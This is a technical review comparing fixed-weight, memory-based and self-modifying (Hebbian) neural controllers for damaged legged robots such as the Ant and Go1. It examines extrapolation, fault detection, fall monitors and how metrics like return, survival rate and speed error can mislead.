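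With its weights fixed, the network lost control in 64 of 100 trials. In the other 36, its average squared error was 0.122, compared with 0.204 for the conventional controller alone and 0.004 for a network that kept learning during the run. The averages leave out the 64 failures, so they make the fixed network look better than it was. Continued learning also had to happen at the right speed, since the error rose to 19.3 with large, unlimited updates.

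This system has one joint and a known target, so the learning network could measure its error at every step. A walking robot with a damaged leg has no record of what each joint should have done. Najarro and Risi tested plastic networks on a leg injury that was absent from training. These networks don't need such a record because their learned rule works without an error signal.

### Outputs for unfamiliar inputs

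The one-number controller applies the same sensible rule at every tilt, but a neural network's rule can change once its inputs fall outside the training data. There are two well-known accounts of how this happens.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, studied networks built from ReLU units, which pass positive values on unchanged and turn negative values into zero. Beyond the training range, the output of such a network soon follows a straight line in any direction away from the origin. This output is accurate only if the correct answer also follows a nearly straight line, and the networks failed on squares, cosines and square roots. The correct response for a walking robot is unlikely to follow a straight line. A small tilt may call for a slight shift of weight, while a large one may call for a different movement, such as a quick step.

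Xu and colleagues also found that the training data must cover all directions for networks to extrapolate well. When one input stayed constant throughout training, the networks extrapolated badly even if the target function was linear. They suggest that extrapolation also fails when training leaves out some combinations of features. One such combination is a command for fast movement with a motionless knee, which is a sign of a dead motor.

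*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) reports a different pattern in networks for images and text. As the inputs became less like the training data, the outputs moved towards a constant, often close to the best single answer the network could give without any input. Unfamiliar inputs produced weaker signals in the later layers than familiar ones, so the network's built-in constants dominated the output. Kang and colleagues also found exceptions, such as images deliberately altered to fool a network.

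The two accounts may describe different kinds of unfamiliar input. Xu and colleagues study inputs that move further and further from the training data in one direction. A joint speed three times higher than any in training would be a similar case. Kang and colleagues use inputs such as rotated digits and noisy photographs, which are perhaps more like an odd combination of ordinary joint readings. If a walking controller reverted to a constant in the same way, its commands would drift towards an average over the whole stride and the legs would stop stepping. That might be harmless with all four feet on the ground, but it could topple a robot in mid-stride.

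Neither study put a network in a control loop, so these applications to robots are guesses. The Go1's network has 48 inputs, far fewer than an image network. Some controllers also use smoother units than ReLU, and Xu and colleagues have only preliminary results for those units. Both studies assume that the correct output for each input stays the same, but damage often changes it.

The steepness of the network's response also matters because it determines how strongly an error feeds back into the loop. *Neural-ESO* (Zhang, Suganda and colleagues, 2026) proves that, in its drone controller, this feedback grows in proportion to the largest change in output that a small change in input can cause. The method caps this steepness during training and runs a conventional estimator alongside the network to correct its mistakes. Under certain assumptions, including a limit on how fast disturbances change,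 the errors then stay within fixed bounds. The network only predicts disturbances, such as the cushion of air under a landing drone, and a conventional controller does the steering. In a Go1, the network has to make the corrections itself, and a response that is too gentle may fail as u = −0.8x does at h = 0.2.

### The same robot under a new description

Damage usually changes the body and the network's inputs together, so it is hard to tell how much each contributes to a failure. *The Robot Is Not Its Description* (Malladi, Sangwan and colleagues, 2026) separates the two with GaugeBench, a test that leaves the robot unchanged and rewrites only its description.

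Malladi and colleagues mainly tested MetaMorph, a type of network that controls many different simulated robots and receives a numerical description of each body along with the sensor readings. The description includes some arbitrary choices, such as which direction of rotation counts as positive at each joint, which angle counts as zero, and the order of the parts. The same bent knee might read +30 degrees under one choice and −30 under another. The team changed these choices, converted the readings and commands to match, and checked in the simulator that equivalent commands still moved the robot in the same way. They then ran three trained networks without changing any weights.

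| Test | Average return |
|---|---|
| 80 robots from training, original descriptions | 4,030.6 |
| 98 new robots | 1,489.6 |
| Same 80 robots, new zero angles | 3,939.2 |
| Same 80 robots, parts in a new order | 1,445.9 |
| Same 80 robots, some joint directions reversed | 146.6 |
| Same 80 robots, all three changes | 51.6 |

Changing how a familiar robot was described to the network did more harm than giving the network a new robot. With all three changes, the network's commands made about 15 percent of the robots do worse than they would have with no torque at all. The networks had not lost any skill, however. When Malladi and colleagues converted the inputs and commands back to the original description, the return was exactly the same as before in all 2,400 cases.

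Like MetaMorph, the related network ModuMorph collapsed, falling from 4,336.5 to 54.1. In a separate simulator, controllers moved modular robots 1.356 metres in the commanded direction with the original descriptions and 1.143 metres on new designs. They moved familiar designs only 0.014 metres when some joint directions were reversed.

These results show that a controller can fail completely on a body that has lost no capability. They are weaker evidence that strange sensor readings alone can cause this, because reversing a joint's direction also makes a positive torque turn the joint the other way. In a further test, Malladi and colleagues changed only the joint readings and torques, and the networks kept 2.5 percent of their return. When they changed only the features taken from the description, the networks kept 37.6 percent. The researchers did not test changing the joint readings without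 the torques.

Reversing the directions of nearly half the joints was also a more drastic change than a typical injury, which leaves most readings and commands with their usual meaning.

The size of a numerical change poorly predicted how much it reduced the networks' return. New zero angles shifted the joint readings by an average of about 15 degrees but reduced return by only 2.3 percent, while reversed directions reduced it by 96 percent.

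Training with reversed joint directions can reduce the problem. Malladi and colleagues trained three more networks with joint directions randomly reversed in about half of the episodes. These networks kept 80.6 percent of their return under new reversals, but their return with the original descriptions was about 10 percent lower than that of the standard networks. They kept only 30.9 percent when the reversals were combined with new zero angles and a new order of parts, which were absent from training.

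### Measuring the shift

The simplest way to measure how unfamiliar an observation is compares each reading with its values in training:

deviation = (reading − training average) ÷ training standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how much the reading typically varied in training. A trunk rotating far faster than usual gets a high score, but a motionless knee just after a command to swing does not, because the knee's speed and the command are each ordinary on their own.

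Kang and colleagues use a measure that can also detect unusual combinations. They train a small classifier to distinguish training inputs from test inputs, then take its average confidence that the test inputs belong to the test set. A score of 0.5 means it can't tell them apart, and a score of 1 means it always can. For a damaged robot, the classifier could compare whole observations from before and after the injury. But any injury the classifier always recognises scores 1, whether the robot limps or falls over.

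The timing of the observations also matters. A robot lying on its side produces very unfamiliar readings, so a measure of unfamiliarity that includes the time after a fall will rise whenever the robot falls, even if it didn't predict the fall.

Another approach is to train a model of the intact body that predicts the next observation from the current observation and the command. The difference between prediction and reality shows whether the body still responds as it used to. For the one-number robot, an intact model predicts 1.2x + u, while the damaged robot moves to 1.2x + hu:

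prediction error = (1 − h) × |u| = 0.8 × (1 − h) × |x|

At a tilt of 0.5, the error is 0.28 for h = 0.3 and 0.32 for h = 0.2. Although these errors are nearly equal, the robot recovers in one case and falls in the other. The error is zero when the robot stands perfectly upright, because the controller then issues no command and a dead motor behaves the same as a healthy one.

For similar reasons, one observation is often not enough to identify a fault. *Mixture-of-Experts RL for Fault-Tolerant Legged Locomotion* uses a second network that estimates which fault the robot has from a series of recent observations. Experiments by Chiappa and colleagues show how much information such a series can contain. One of their controllers received the exact changes to the robot's limbs, and another inferred them from the last 30 steps of movement. On the Ant, with limb dimensions up to 30 percent above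 or below normal, the controller with the exact figures scored 1,723 and the one that inferred them scored 1,700. On a simulated two-legged runner, the scores were 1,469 and 1,402. Both controllers had trained on varied bodies, so they had learned to use this information.

According to *Morphology-Conditioned World Model for Cross-Embodiment Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2026), a model of a single robot body usually has to be retrained from scratch after even a small change in the robot's motors or limb length. This sensitivity is useful for detecting that the body has changed, but if the model also fails after harmless changes, its failure can't be used to distinguish a dangerous injury from a minor one.

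Mann and colleagues looked for a direct link between prediction error and lost performance in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Internal Models Is Correlated with Reward* (2021). Their test, PyBullet-M, changes the limb length and mass of standard simulated robots. They trained controllers to earn reward, trained models to predict the robots' movements, and tested both on the altered bodies. The models' prediction error on these bodies was correlated with how much reward the controllers lost.

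The correlation supports using prediction error as a rough sign of trouble, but it may arise largely because bigger changes to the body are harder for both the model and the controller. A stricter test would compare changes of the same size and check whether prediction error still shows which ones the controller can handle. Longer or heavier limbs also differ from dead motors, where a model's error depends on how much the controller uses the affected joint.

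### Forecasting a fall

Unfamiliar inputs do not give a clear warning of failure. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) points out that it is often unclear how a new situation relates to the range in which a controller works reliably, so failures may come abruptly. The one-number robot's reliable range has a boundary at h = 0.25, and neither the tilt nor the prediction error changes noticeably as the motor's health crosses it.

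A more promising method is to estimate whether the robot can still recover from its current state. *Active Reachability Learning for Humanoid Recoverability Monitoring* (2026) describes a monitor that does this for a walking humanoid. A separate balancing controller takes over when the monitor estimates that the walking controller can't recover, or when the estimate is too uncertain. The monitor raised no false alarms during undisturbed walking or gentle pushes, and it predicted every eventual fall. Under the most severe disturbances, a confident prediction came an average of 0.58 seconds before the torso hit the ground. That may be too late to prevent some falls, but it leaves time to soften them.

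The monitor also reduced failures when the walking controller had very noisy readings and sensor blackouts, which resemble some kinds of sensor damage. Weak motors and lost limbs are a harder test because they change which states the robot can recover from. The one-number robot can recover from a tilt of 3 with a healthy motor, but not with one at half strength. A monitor that had learned the limits of the intact body would report no danger in either case, so after damage it would also have to estimate the motor's condition.

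## One unseen leg injury: fixed and self-modifying networks

A plastic network keeps changing its own weights while the robot runs, so it might adjust to an injury without a separate estimate of what has failed. Najarro and Risi tested this on the Ant in 2020. They trained plastic and fixed-weight networks on both the intact robot and one with a damaged right front leg, then tested the networks on a robot with a damaged left front leg. The fixed-weight network barely left its starting position. The plastic network walked, though less than half as far as on the intact body.

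The damage affects part of one leg and is present from the first step of the episode, so neither network is tested on a leg that fails partway through.

### The update rule

Both networks have 28 inputs, two layers of 128 and 64 units, and 8 outputs, one for each motor. Each unit multiplies its incoming signals by the weights of their connections, adds up the results and squeezes the sum into the range from −1 to 1. The number of weights is

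28 × 128 + 128 × 64 + 64 × 8 = 12,288

Training sets the fixed network's weights directly. The plastic network starts every episode with random weights between −0.1 and 0.1, and after each time step every weight changes by

Δw = η × (A × x × y + B × x + C × y + D)

Here x is the activity of the sending unit and y is the activity of the receiving unit. The first term is Hebbian, named after the psychologist Donald Hebb, whose theory is often summarised as "neurons that fire together, wire together". If A is positive, this term raises the weight when x and y have the same sign and lowers it when their signs differ. The B term depends only on the sending unit and the C term only on the receiving unit. D adds the same amount at every step. The learning rate η scales the whole change.

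Suppose one connection has η = 0.1, A = 0.5, B = 0.2, C = −0.1 and D = 0.05. With x = 0.8 and y = 0.5, the four terms are 0.2, 0.16, −0.05 and 0.05, so the weight rises by 0.1 × 0.36 = 0.036. If the sending unit then drops to zero while the receiving unit stays at 0.5, only the last two terms remain, and they cancel out, so the weight stops changing. An injury can affect the weights this way because it changes the sensor readings and therefore the activity of the units.

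Each connection has its own five coefficients, for a total of 61,440 across the network, and these stay fixed throughout an episode. The network receives no reward or error signal while the robot walks, so it has no direct information about whether its weight changes are helping.

Najarro and Risi compared simpler versions of the rule only on a car-racing task, where the version with just the A term failed and the fuller versions succeeded.

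### Evolving the coefficients

The training method is an evolution strategy, applied to the coefficients instead of the weights. Each of the 500 copies in a round starts with random weights and controls the robot for 1,000 steps. Its fitness F is the distance walked along a fixed axis, averaged over the intact body and the one with the damaged right leg. After each round, the coefficients change as follows:

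new h = h + α / (nσ) × (F₁ε₁ + F₂ε₂ + … + Fₙεₙ)

In this formula, h is the full list of coefficients, n is the number of copies, εᵢ is the random noise added to copy i, σ is the size of the noise and α sets the size of the update. Only the coefficients, not the weights from each episode, carry over to the next round. The same procedure trains the fixed network, but it adjusts the 12,288 weights themselves instead of coefficients. Both networks have the same layout and train on the same two bodies.

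### The six results

Najarro and Risi count a body as solved if the robot moves steadily away from its start and travels at least 100 units. The table gives the average distance and spread over 100 test episodes.

| Body | In training | Fixed weights | Plastic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | Yes | 1,604 ± 171 | 1,051 ± 113 |
| Damaged right front leg | Yes | 1,431 ± 54 | 1,019 ± 116 |
| Damaged left front leg | No | 68 ± 56 | 452 ± 95 |

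With the plastic network, the robot walked 43 percent as far with the unseen injury as it did intact. With the fixed network, it walked only 4 percent as far. On the two familiar bodies, however, the plastic network's distance was about 30 percent shorter than the fixed network's. Najarro and Risi suggest that the plastic network needs time to build up its weights in each episode, and that it may need longer training because it has five times as many trainable numbers.

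The 100-unit threshold is low. The plastic network passed it despite travelling less than half its normal distance, so the distances are more informative than whether the task was classed as solved.

These scores are also the best from a single training run, so they show what the method can achieve, not what a new run would typically produce. Najarro and Risi report that no run of the fixed network solved the unseen injury. Some plastic networks did, but performance varied widely, and the paper doesn't say how many succeeded. It gives the number of runs as three in one place and five in another. The table contains the best solutions "on each of the morphologies", which may mean that the network scoring 452 was chosen for its score on the unseen injury. That would make the test less strict, although the fixed network would have had the same advantage and still reached only 68.

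The unseen injury is roughly the mirror image of the one seen in training. A controller that treated left and right alike would have handled both, so the fixed network must have learned a one-sided gait. Perhaps it relied on the left front leg, which was healthy in both training bodies. The failure is narrow, and one more training body might have prevented it.

A follow-up, *Testing the Genomic Bottleneck Hypothesis in Hebbian Meta-Learning* (Palm, Najarro and Risi, 2020), supports this. It rebuilt the experiment with new software and trained on four bodies: intact, left front leg damaged, right front leg damaged, and rear legs lengthened by half. The unseen body now had front legs lengthened by half. With both injuries in training, the robot controlled by the fixed network walked 839 units with the left leg damaged and 1,891 with the right leg damaged.

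| Network | Distance on the unseen body |
|---|---|
| Fixed weights | 202 ± 174 |
| Fixed weights with memory (LSTM) | 314 ± 115 |
| Plastic | 364 ± 131 |

The plastic network again did best, but the fixed network's average was now above the old 100-unit threshold. An LSTM (long short-term memory network), which has fixed weights but carries information between steps in an internal memory, did almost as well as the plastic network. Memory may therefore provide much of the benefit. Later fixed-weight controllers, such as *LocoFormer* (2025), use a long memory to adjust to faults not seen in training.

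### Disabled legs on animal-like robots

In *Bio-Inspired Plastic Neural Networks*, Leung, Haomachai and colleagues (2025) applied the same update rule to two robots more complex than the Ant: a six-legged robot with 18 joints, modelled on a dung beetle, and a four-legged robot with 16 joints, modelled on a gecko. They trained the networks in simulation on intact robots, without varying the terrain, friction or mass distribution.

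They also added a step called max normalisation. After each update, the program divides every weight in a layer by the layer's largest absolute weight, which keeps all the weights between −1 and 1. Otherwise, repeated updates can make the weights grow without limit.

In simulation, the plastic, fixed and LSTM networks for the beetle-like robot reached similar scores. When tested on the physical robot, the fastest plastic network made it walk at about 7 cm per second, while the fixed and LSTM networks barely moved it in 20 seconds. The physical robot was intact but differed from the simulated one. For example, its mass was less symmetrically distributed. The fixed and LSTM networks had apparently become too dependent on details of the simulation.

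Leung and colleagues tested leg damage on the gecko-like robot. They disabled a leg by holding all its joints at a constant default position.

| Condition | Approximate speed |
|---|---|
| Intact, flat ground | 12 cm/s |
| Intact, uneven ground | 6 cm/s |
| Left front leg disabled | 5 cm/s |
| Right hind leg disabled | 5 cm/s |
| Both front legs disabled | 4 cm/s |

The speeds on flat and uneven ground come from the physical robot. The leg tests appear to have run on hardware too, because Leung and colleagues plot the speeds from those tests alongside the others and say they transferred the gecko-like robot's controller to a physical robot for evaluation.

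Neither the gecko-like robot nor the beetle-like robot shows that changing weights helped a robot walk with a disabled leg. The gecko-like robot still walked with both front legs disabled, but the leg tests included no fixed or LSTM network for comparison. The robot may be easy to keep upright, and a leg held in its default position can still prop up the body, unlike a limp or missing one. The comparison between networks used the beetle-like robot, which was undamaged.

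### Two unseen injuries

Dittrich, van Diggelen and Floreano (2026), in *Hebbian Attractor Networks for Robot Locomotion*, also used the Ant and followed the 2020 design more closely. They damaged the robot by greatly shortening the lower part of one leg. The training bodies were the intact robot and robots with a short front right or front left leg. The two unseen bodies had a short rear left or rear right leg. They trained each type of network from 15 random starting points and tested every trained network 30 times on each body.

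The study compared two versions of a plastic network, both using max normalisation. One updates its weights at every step. The other updates them at every tenth step, using each unit's average activity over the last 20 steps. The study also compared them with a fixed-weight network trained with PPO.

PPO scored significantly higher on the three training bodies, but the plastic networks scored higher on both unseen ones. The two plastic versions did not differ significantly. These results are stronger evidence than the 2020 table because the scores are averages over 15 networks rather than the best of one run, and because the rear-leg injuries are not just mirror images of the training injuries.

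The PPO network trained for 1 billion simulated steps, and each plastic version trained for 6 billion. It is hard to tell which side this difference favoured. Evolution strategies generally need more steps to reach the same performance, and extra training could have made the PPO network better on all five bodies or just more specialised on the first three.

A bigger problem is that the fixed and plastic networks also had different training methods. The 2020 experiment used an evolution strategy for both, but this one used PPO for the fixed network and an evolution strategy for the plastic one. On a simulated swimming robot without damage, Dittrich and colleagues' fixed networks scored about 135 with PPO and about 361 with an evolution strategy, almost the same as the plastic networks' 364. Comparing only the PPO and plastic networks on that task would have made an effect of the training method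 look like a benefit of plasticity. The damage test had no fixed network trained with an evolution strategy, so the training method could also explain its result.

Plastic networks can also be unreliable to train. When Dittrich and colleagues trained them to make an undamaged Go1 walk, 13 of 60 training runs produced no stable gait.

### Does the network learn the injury?

A natural explanation for these results is that the plastic network learns about the injured leg. Its weights start at random, and sensor readings from the damaged body change them until, after a short time, they suit that body. The 2020 paper similarly describes the weights as organising themselves and converging to good values.

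Ferigo, Iacca and colleagues (2022), in *Evolving Hebbian Learning Rules in Voxel-based Soft Robots*, propose a test for this kind of explanation. A network that has learned a skill should keep it when its weights are frozen. If it loses the skill, the weight changes were helping to produce the movement.

Ferigo and colleagues evolved plastic networks for two simulated soft robots, a two-legged one and a worm. Once a second, they copied the current weights and measured how fast the robot moved in a new run with those weights frozen. Weights copied in the first few seconds worked badly, but those copied after about 5 seconds for the worm and 10 to 20 seconds for the two-legged robot produced fast movement, so these networks passed the test. They then evolved new networks with normalised weights. Robots with these networks moved at least as well while the weights could change, but freezing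 the weights at any moment left the robots almost motionless.

Dittrich and colleagues ran a similar test on an undamaged HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. In the version that updated its weights at every step, the weights rose and fell in time with the legs, at the same main frequencies, about 4 and 8 cycles per second. When the updates stopped, the reward dropped sharply and the robot could no longer run, so the weight changes evidently helped drive the gait's rhythm. In a version with slower updates and averaged activity, the weights settled early in the episode, and freezing them had little effect.

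| Freezing test | Limit on weights | Result of freezing |
|---|---|---|
| Ferigo and colleagues, soft robots | None | Robot keeps moving once the weights have had 5 to 20 seconds |
| Ferigo and colleagues, soft robots | Normalised | Robot almost stops |
| Dittrich and colleagues, HalfCheetah, updates at every step | Normalised | Robot stops running |
| Dittrich and colleagues, HalfCheetah, slower updates | Normalised | Little effect |
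| Najarro and Risi, Ant | None | Robot keeps walking once the weights have had 30 to 80 steps |

Dittrich and colleagues conclude that, in their setting, evolution "tunes a co-dynamic system" in which weights and body move together, and does not create a mechanism for learning. The beetle-like robot fits this description because its weights moved in a repeating loop while it walked, and both the loop and the legs stopped when someone lifted the robot off the floor.

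It is less certain how far this applies to the 2020 result. Dittrich and colleagues list the 2020 network among those with max normalisation, but the 2020 paper's appendix describes the Ant's weights as unbounded. Najarro and Risi also ran their own freezing test, the last one in the table, and their robot passed. The 2020 network seems to learn to walk within an episode, by Ferigo and colleagues' definition.

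The plastic network starts from random weights on every body, so it has to develop a gait even when all four legs are healthy. The weights it reaches on the damaged robot might suit that particular injury, or they might produce a general-purpose gait that tolerates many injuries. An experimenter could help tell these apart by letting the network settle on the intact robot, freezing its weights, and moving them to the robot with the damaged left leg. If they worked as well as weights that had developed on the damaged robot, the network would have learned nothing specific to the injury. Najarro and Risi did not report such a test, and Dittrich and colleagues froze weights only on HalfCheetah, not on the damaged Ant. On the Ant, the weights of all their plastic networks kept cycling, even in the version designed to let them settle, so freezing might well have stopped those robots too.

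In two further tests in the 2020 paper, Najarro and Risi studied recovery from disturbances that left the robot's body unchanged. In the first, they set a third of the weights to zero in the middle of an episode, and the network rebuilt them within a few steps. In the second, they held the robot in place by forcing all the motor commands to their maximum for 100 steps, and it was walking normally again about 50 steps after they stopped. The network returned to a working gait both times, but these tests don't show whether it can adapt to a damaged body.

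A third possible explanation is that random starting weights act as a kind of varied training. The evolved coefficients have to work from thousands of different starting points, which may favour robust solutions whether or not the weights later adapt to the body. Leung and colleagues mention this possibility for their beetle-like robot, but add that their LSTM started each episode with random memory values and still failed on the real robot, so randomness alone is probably not enough. Palm and colleagues suggest that the coefficients may describe one specific pattern of weight changes instead of a general way of learning, because every connection has its own rule. They tried to test this by making connections share rules, but those networks failed even on the training bodies, so the experiment could not settle the question. *Evolving and Merging Hebbian Learning Rules* (2021), however, reports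 that sharing rules produced a more robust controller with far fewer trainable numbers.

*Fast Plasticity Recalibrates a Frozen World Model*, by Hong, Park and Pesaranghader (2026), shows what better evidence would look like. Their controller chooses commands by using a frozen network to predict their results. After every step, it compares the prediction with what happened and adds a fraction of the error to a running correction of just 512 numbers. A simulated two-legged walker scored 985 when intact, 705 with all its motors 40 percent weaker, and 861 with the same weakened motors and the correction switched on.

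Hong and colleagues also checked that the correction contained information about the body. In a version with a larger correction, its average size was 0.48 on the intact walker, 2.27 with motors 30 percent weaker and 3.91 with motors 40 percent weaker. On the weakened robots, predictions made with the stored correction had 4 to 19 percent less error than the same predictions made without it. The method helped little on a hopping robot with motors 30 percent weaker, which scored about 7 without the correction and 14 with it, compared with 567 when intact. The method also relies on an error signal, which the Hebbian rule lacks, so its success doesn't show that Hebbian networks store similar information. Similar measurements on the damaged Ant could show whether they do.

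The freezing results therefore weaken the explanation that the plastic network's weights store a learned solution, but they don't change the measured distances. The injured robot walked 452 units with this network, whether the weights stored a solution or drove the rhythm. The explanation does affect predictions about what else the network can do. A network that learns its body might improve with more time and cope with many kinds of damage, whereas one whose weights only help to keep a rhythm going may tolerate only injuries that leave this rhythm workable.

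Ferigo and colleagues found an advantage for plastic networks when the damage came in the middle of a run. Halfway through each 60-second run, every block of the soft robot had a 50 percent chance of losing its ability to expand and contract. Both robots moved significantly faster with plastic networks than with fixed ones, whichever of the three sets of sensors they used. The same evolutionary method had trained both kinds of network. But their training had also included random breakages of this sort, so the test shows how well the networks handled new patterns of a familiar kind of damage.

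### Beyond the trained episode length

All the distances in the 2020 experiment come from episodes of 1,000 steps, the same length as in training. To test longer runs, Schmidgall and Hays (2021), in *Stable Lifelong Learning*, trained three plastic networks with the same update rule on an undamaged Ant, for episodes of 250, 500 and 1,000 steps, and then ran each one past its trained length.

All three networks stopped gaining reward almost as soon as they passed it. Total reward levelled off for two of them, but the network trained for 250 steps began to lose reward as the robot flipped onto its back and waved its legs without getting anywhere.

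The timing is striking because the networks have no clock among their inputs. Schmidgall and Hays do not isolate the cause, but one possibility is the D term in the update rule, which adds the same amount to a weight at every step. If η × D is 0.01 for some connection, this term alone adds 10 to the weight over 1,000 steps and 20 over 2,000. Evolution selects coefficients only by how the robot performs within the trained length, so it can favor ones that produce a good gait during that time and ruin it afterwards. Large weights are not always harmful, however. Some weights in Ferigo and colleagues' soft robots grew into the hundreds, and the robots still moved well for the full 60 seconds they were trained for.

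The breakdown also doesn't happen in every case. On the simpler task of balancing a pole on a cart, plastic networks with the same rule lasted roughly 15 times as long as their training episodes on average, although versions with internal feedback connections lasted only about 1.3 times as long. Schmidgall and Hays also built plastic networks from spiking units, which send brief all-or-nothing pulses instead of continuous signals. On the Ant, these networks scored slightly lower within the trained length but kept walking beyond it. The version trained for 1,000 steps gained reward at a steady rate throughout the test.

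Unlike the 2020 experiment, which used the Bullet simulator and started the network from random weights, they used MuJoCo and evolved the starting weights along with the coefficients. They also tested only one network for each episode length and did not test damaged bodies. The original network might last longer, or it might fail sooner on an injured robot.

This objection undermines the idea that the plastic network would keep adapting for as long as the robot is in use. A robot that copes with a bad leg for 1,000 steps and then falls has gained very little time, but its injury would still count as solved in the 2020 test. The objection doesn't affect the comparison between 452 and 68, since both networks walked for the length they had trained for.

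Max normalisation limits the size of the weights, but Schmidgall and Hays didn't test whether it prevents the breakdown. Freezing the weights after the first 80 steps or so would stop any drift in a network like the original one, which can walk with frozen weights. The robot would then have an ordinary fixed-weight controller, with no way to change its weights if another leg failed.

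## Measures for a single damage condition

A damaged robot can be scored on measures other than distance, and the choice of measure can affect which controller looks best. You and colleagues report three scores for their Go1 networks: return, survival rate and the error in following a commanded speed. The table gives the results for their plain network, which receives all 48 observation numbers at once. Each score for the damaged robot is an average over the 1,782 held-out conditions with two weakened or dead motors, but the same measures apply to a single condition.

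| Training | Tested on | Return | Survival rate | Speed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact robot only | Intact robot | 33.88 | 1.00 | 0.052 |
| Intact robot only | Damaged robots | 16.89 | 0.69 | 0.205 |
| Damage included | Damaged robots | 19.98 | 0.88 | 0.324 |
| Damage included | Intact robot | 24.85 | 1.00 | 0.306 |

Training on damage raised return and survival on the damaged robots, but it made the speed error worse, even on the intact robot.

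### Return and distance

Return adds up the reward r from every step until the robot falls or time runs out at step T:

return = r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T

The total score doesn't separate how well the robot walked from how long it lasted. A robot that earns 2 points a second and falls after 10 seconds gets the same 20 points as one that limps for 20 seconds at 1 point a second.

Return sometimes measures little more than how long the robot stayed up. *Adapting Rapid Motor Adaptation for Bipedal Robots* (2022) reports both return and time upright for several controllers of a simulated two-legged robot, in episodes of up to 20 seconds. One controller lasted 7.1 seconds on average and earned 158.5 points, another lasted 11.4 seconds and earned 273.6, and a third lasted 14.0 seconds and earned 335.8. All three earned between 22 and 24 points per second, so nearly all of the difference in return came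 from how long the robot stayed up.

Return also depends on the reward formula and episode length, so totals from different studies are rarely comparable. For example, Dittrich and colleagues ran their damaged Ant for 500 steps, while Najarro and Risi ran theirs for 1,000.

Distance is easier to picture and has no weights for the designer to choose:

distance = final position − starting position, along a fixed axis

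Distance along a fixed axis measures progress in one direction, however the robot achieves it, so a robot that slides on its belly can outscore one that walks slowly. The measure can also underrate a robot damaged on one side, which may veer towards that side. If the robot walks a half circle 10 metres across, it covers almost 16 metres but may finish no further along the axis than it started.

Distances also need a scale. In its real-world tests, *RMA* (2021), a study of fast adaptation in four-legged robots, divides the distance travelled by the maximum for the task, so a score of 1 means the robot covered the whole course. Distance is less useful for a Go1 robot that follows a user's commands, because the right response may be to turn on the spot or stand still.

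### Falls

The survival rate counts only whether the robot fell:

survival rate = episodes without a fall ÷ all episodes

A robot that stalls but stays upright gets a perfect survival score. The survival rate also depends on the time limit. If 69 percent of robots survive 20 seconds and the risk of falling stays constant, 0.69 × 0.69, or about 48 percent, will survive 40 seconds. The risk may well be highest in the first few seconds after damage, in which case a longer test would lower the rate by less.

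Small tests give imprecise survival rates. The typical random error is

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

where p is the survival rate and n is the number of independent episodes. With 100 episodes and a rate of 0.69, the standard error is about 0.05, so a second controller that scores 0.75 might be no better.

The time to the first fall shows whether the robot collapsed at once or nearly reached the end. *RMA* converts it to a scale from 0 to 1:

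normalised time to fall = time before the fall ÷ maximum length of the episode

When the score is the fraction of the episode a robot completes before falling, a robot that never falls scores 1, even if it was about to fall when the episode ended. The average score is 0.5 whether every robot falls halfway through or half fall immediately and the rest never fall. Reporting the survival rate alongside the average distinguishes these two cases.

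When damage begins partway through an episode, survival time should be measured from the moment of damage. In Gravina and colleagues' 25-second runs, faults begin after 5 seconds. A robot that falls one second later has lasted 24 percent of the whole run but only 5 percent of the 20 seconds that follow the damage.

### Following a commanded speed

You and colleagues measure speed error as a root-mean-square:

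speed error = √(average of (commanded velocity − actual velocity)²)

Root-mean-square error gives large errors extra weight because it squares them. If a robot is off by 0.1 for half of the time and by 0.5 for the other half, the average error is 0.30, but the root-mean-square error is 0.36.

Falls can make the average error misleadingly low, because a robot that falls early usually stops contributing to it, while one that keeps staggering adds large errors. This could explain part of the rise from 0.205 to 0.324 on the damaged robots, since the network trained on damage kept more of them upright, probably including some that could hardly walk.

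It can't be the whole explanation, though, because the network trained on damage follows commands poorly even on the intact robot. Neither network ever fell in that condition, but the speed error was 0.306 for the network trained on damage and 0.052 for the other.

Three other types of network had almost the same results on the intact robot after training on damage, with speed errors between 0.307 and 0.311 and returns between 23.8 and 24.9. This suggests that all of these networks learned similar cautious behaviour. They may respond to only part of the command, or hardly move at all. You et al. don't describe the gaits, but measuring how far the robots travelled would help show which explanation is right. If the robots were barely moving, a survival rate of 0.88 would be much less impressive.

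### Success above a threshold

Many studies reduce an episode to a yes-or-no result:

success = 1 if the score reaches the threshold, otherwise 0

The success rate is the share of episodes that succeed. It is easy to understand, but it treats a near miss like a total failure and a bare pass like a perfect run. It also depends on the threshold for success. With the unseen injury, Najarro and Risi's plastic network reached 452 units and their fixed network reached 68, so only the plastic one passed their threshold of 100. Both would have passed at a threshold of 50 and failed at 500.

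A robot can also fail to reach a threshold for reasons unrelated to its controller. *Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?* (2026), a comparison of training methods for four-legged robots, requires each robot to travel a distance that depends on its size. In a 6-second episode, the large robot Spot would have to cover 72 percent of the distance possible at its top commanded speed, starting from rest. Even a perfect walker on flat ground would pass only about half the test levels. The study therefore lengthens Spot's episodes to 15.6 seconds, which lowers the requirement to 28 percent, close to that of the other robots.

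A robot that follows every command exactly can still fail a level, because some commands make it turn and it may not get far enough. With perfect control, Spot would succeed on about 62 percent of the levels, the Go1 and Go2 on 70 percent, and a robot called Barkour on 95 percent. A success rate of 60 percent would therefore be close to the maximum for Spot but far below it for Barkour. Damage can also lower the maximum, by a different amount for each damage condition.

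### Five networks on the damaged Go1

You et al. compared five types of network of about the same size and trained each type three times. The first is a plain network. The second computes each joint's command separately, without information about the other joints' angles or speeds. The third, a graph network, lets neighbouring joints exchange information. The fourth also stores information about 16 connections between joints. The fifth, the body-structured network, adds five larger units, one for each leg and one for the ring of four hips, so that information can pass through a whole leg at once.

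The table shows how the five types did on damaged robots after training only on the intact one.

| Network | Return | Survival rate | Speed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 16.89 | 0.69 | 0.205 |
| Separate joints | 13.87 | 0.57 | 0.208 |
| Graph | 12.99 | 0.70 | 0.342 |
| Joints and connections | 15.32 | 0.63 | 0.195 |
| Body-structured | 15.59 | 0.60 | 0.207 |

A different network did best on each measure. The leads in survival and speed error are smaller than the variation between training runs, so they may be due to chance. The graph network's results are harder to attribute to chance. It kept about as many robots upright as the plain network, but it had the lowest return and by far the largest speed error. Its speed error was also large on the intact robot, at 0.302, so it may have learned the same cautious behaviour as the networks trained on damage.

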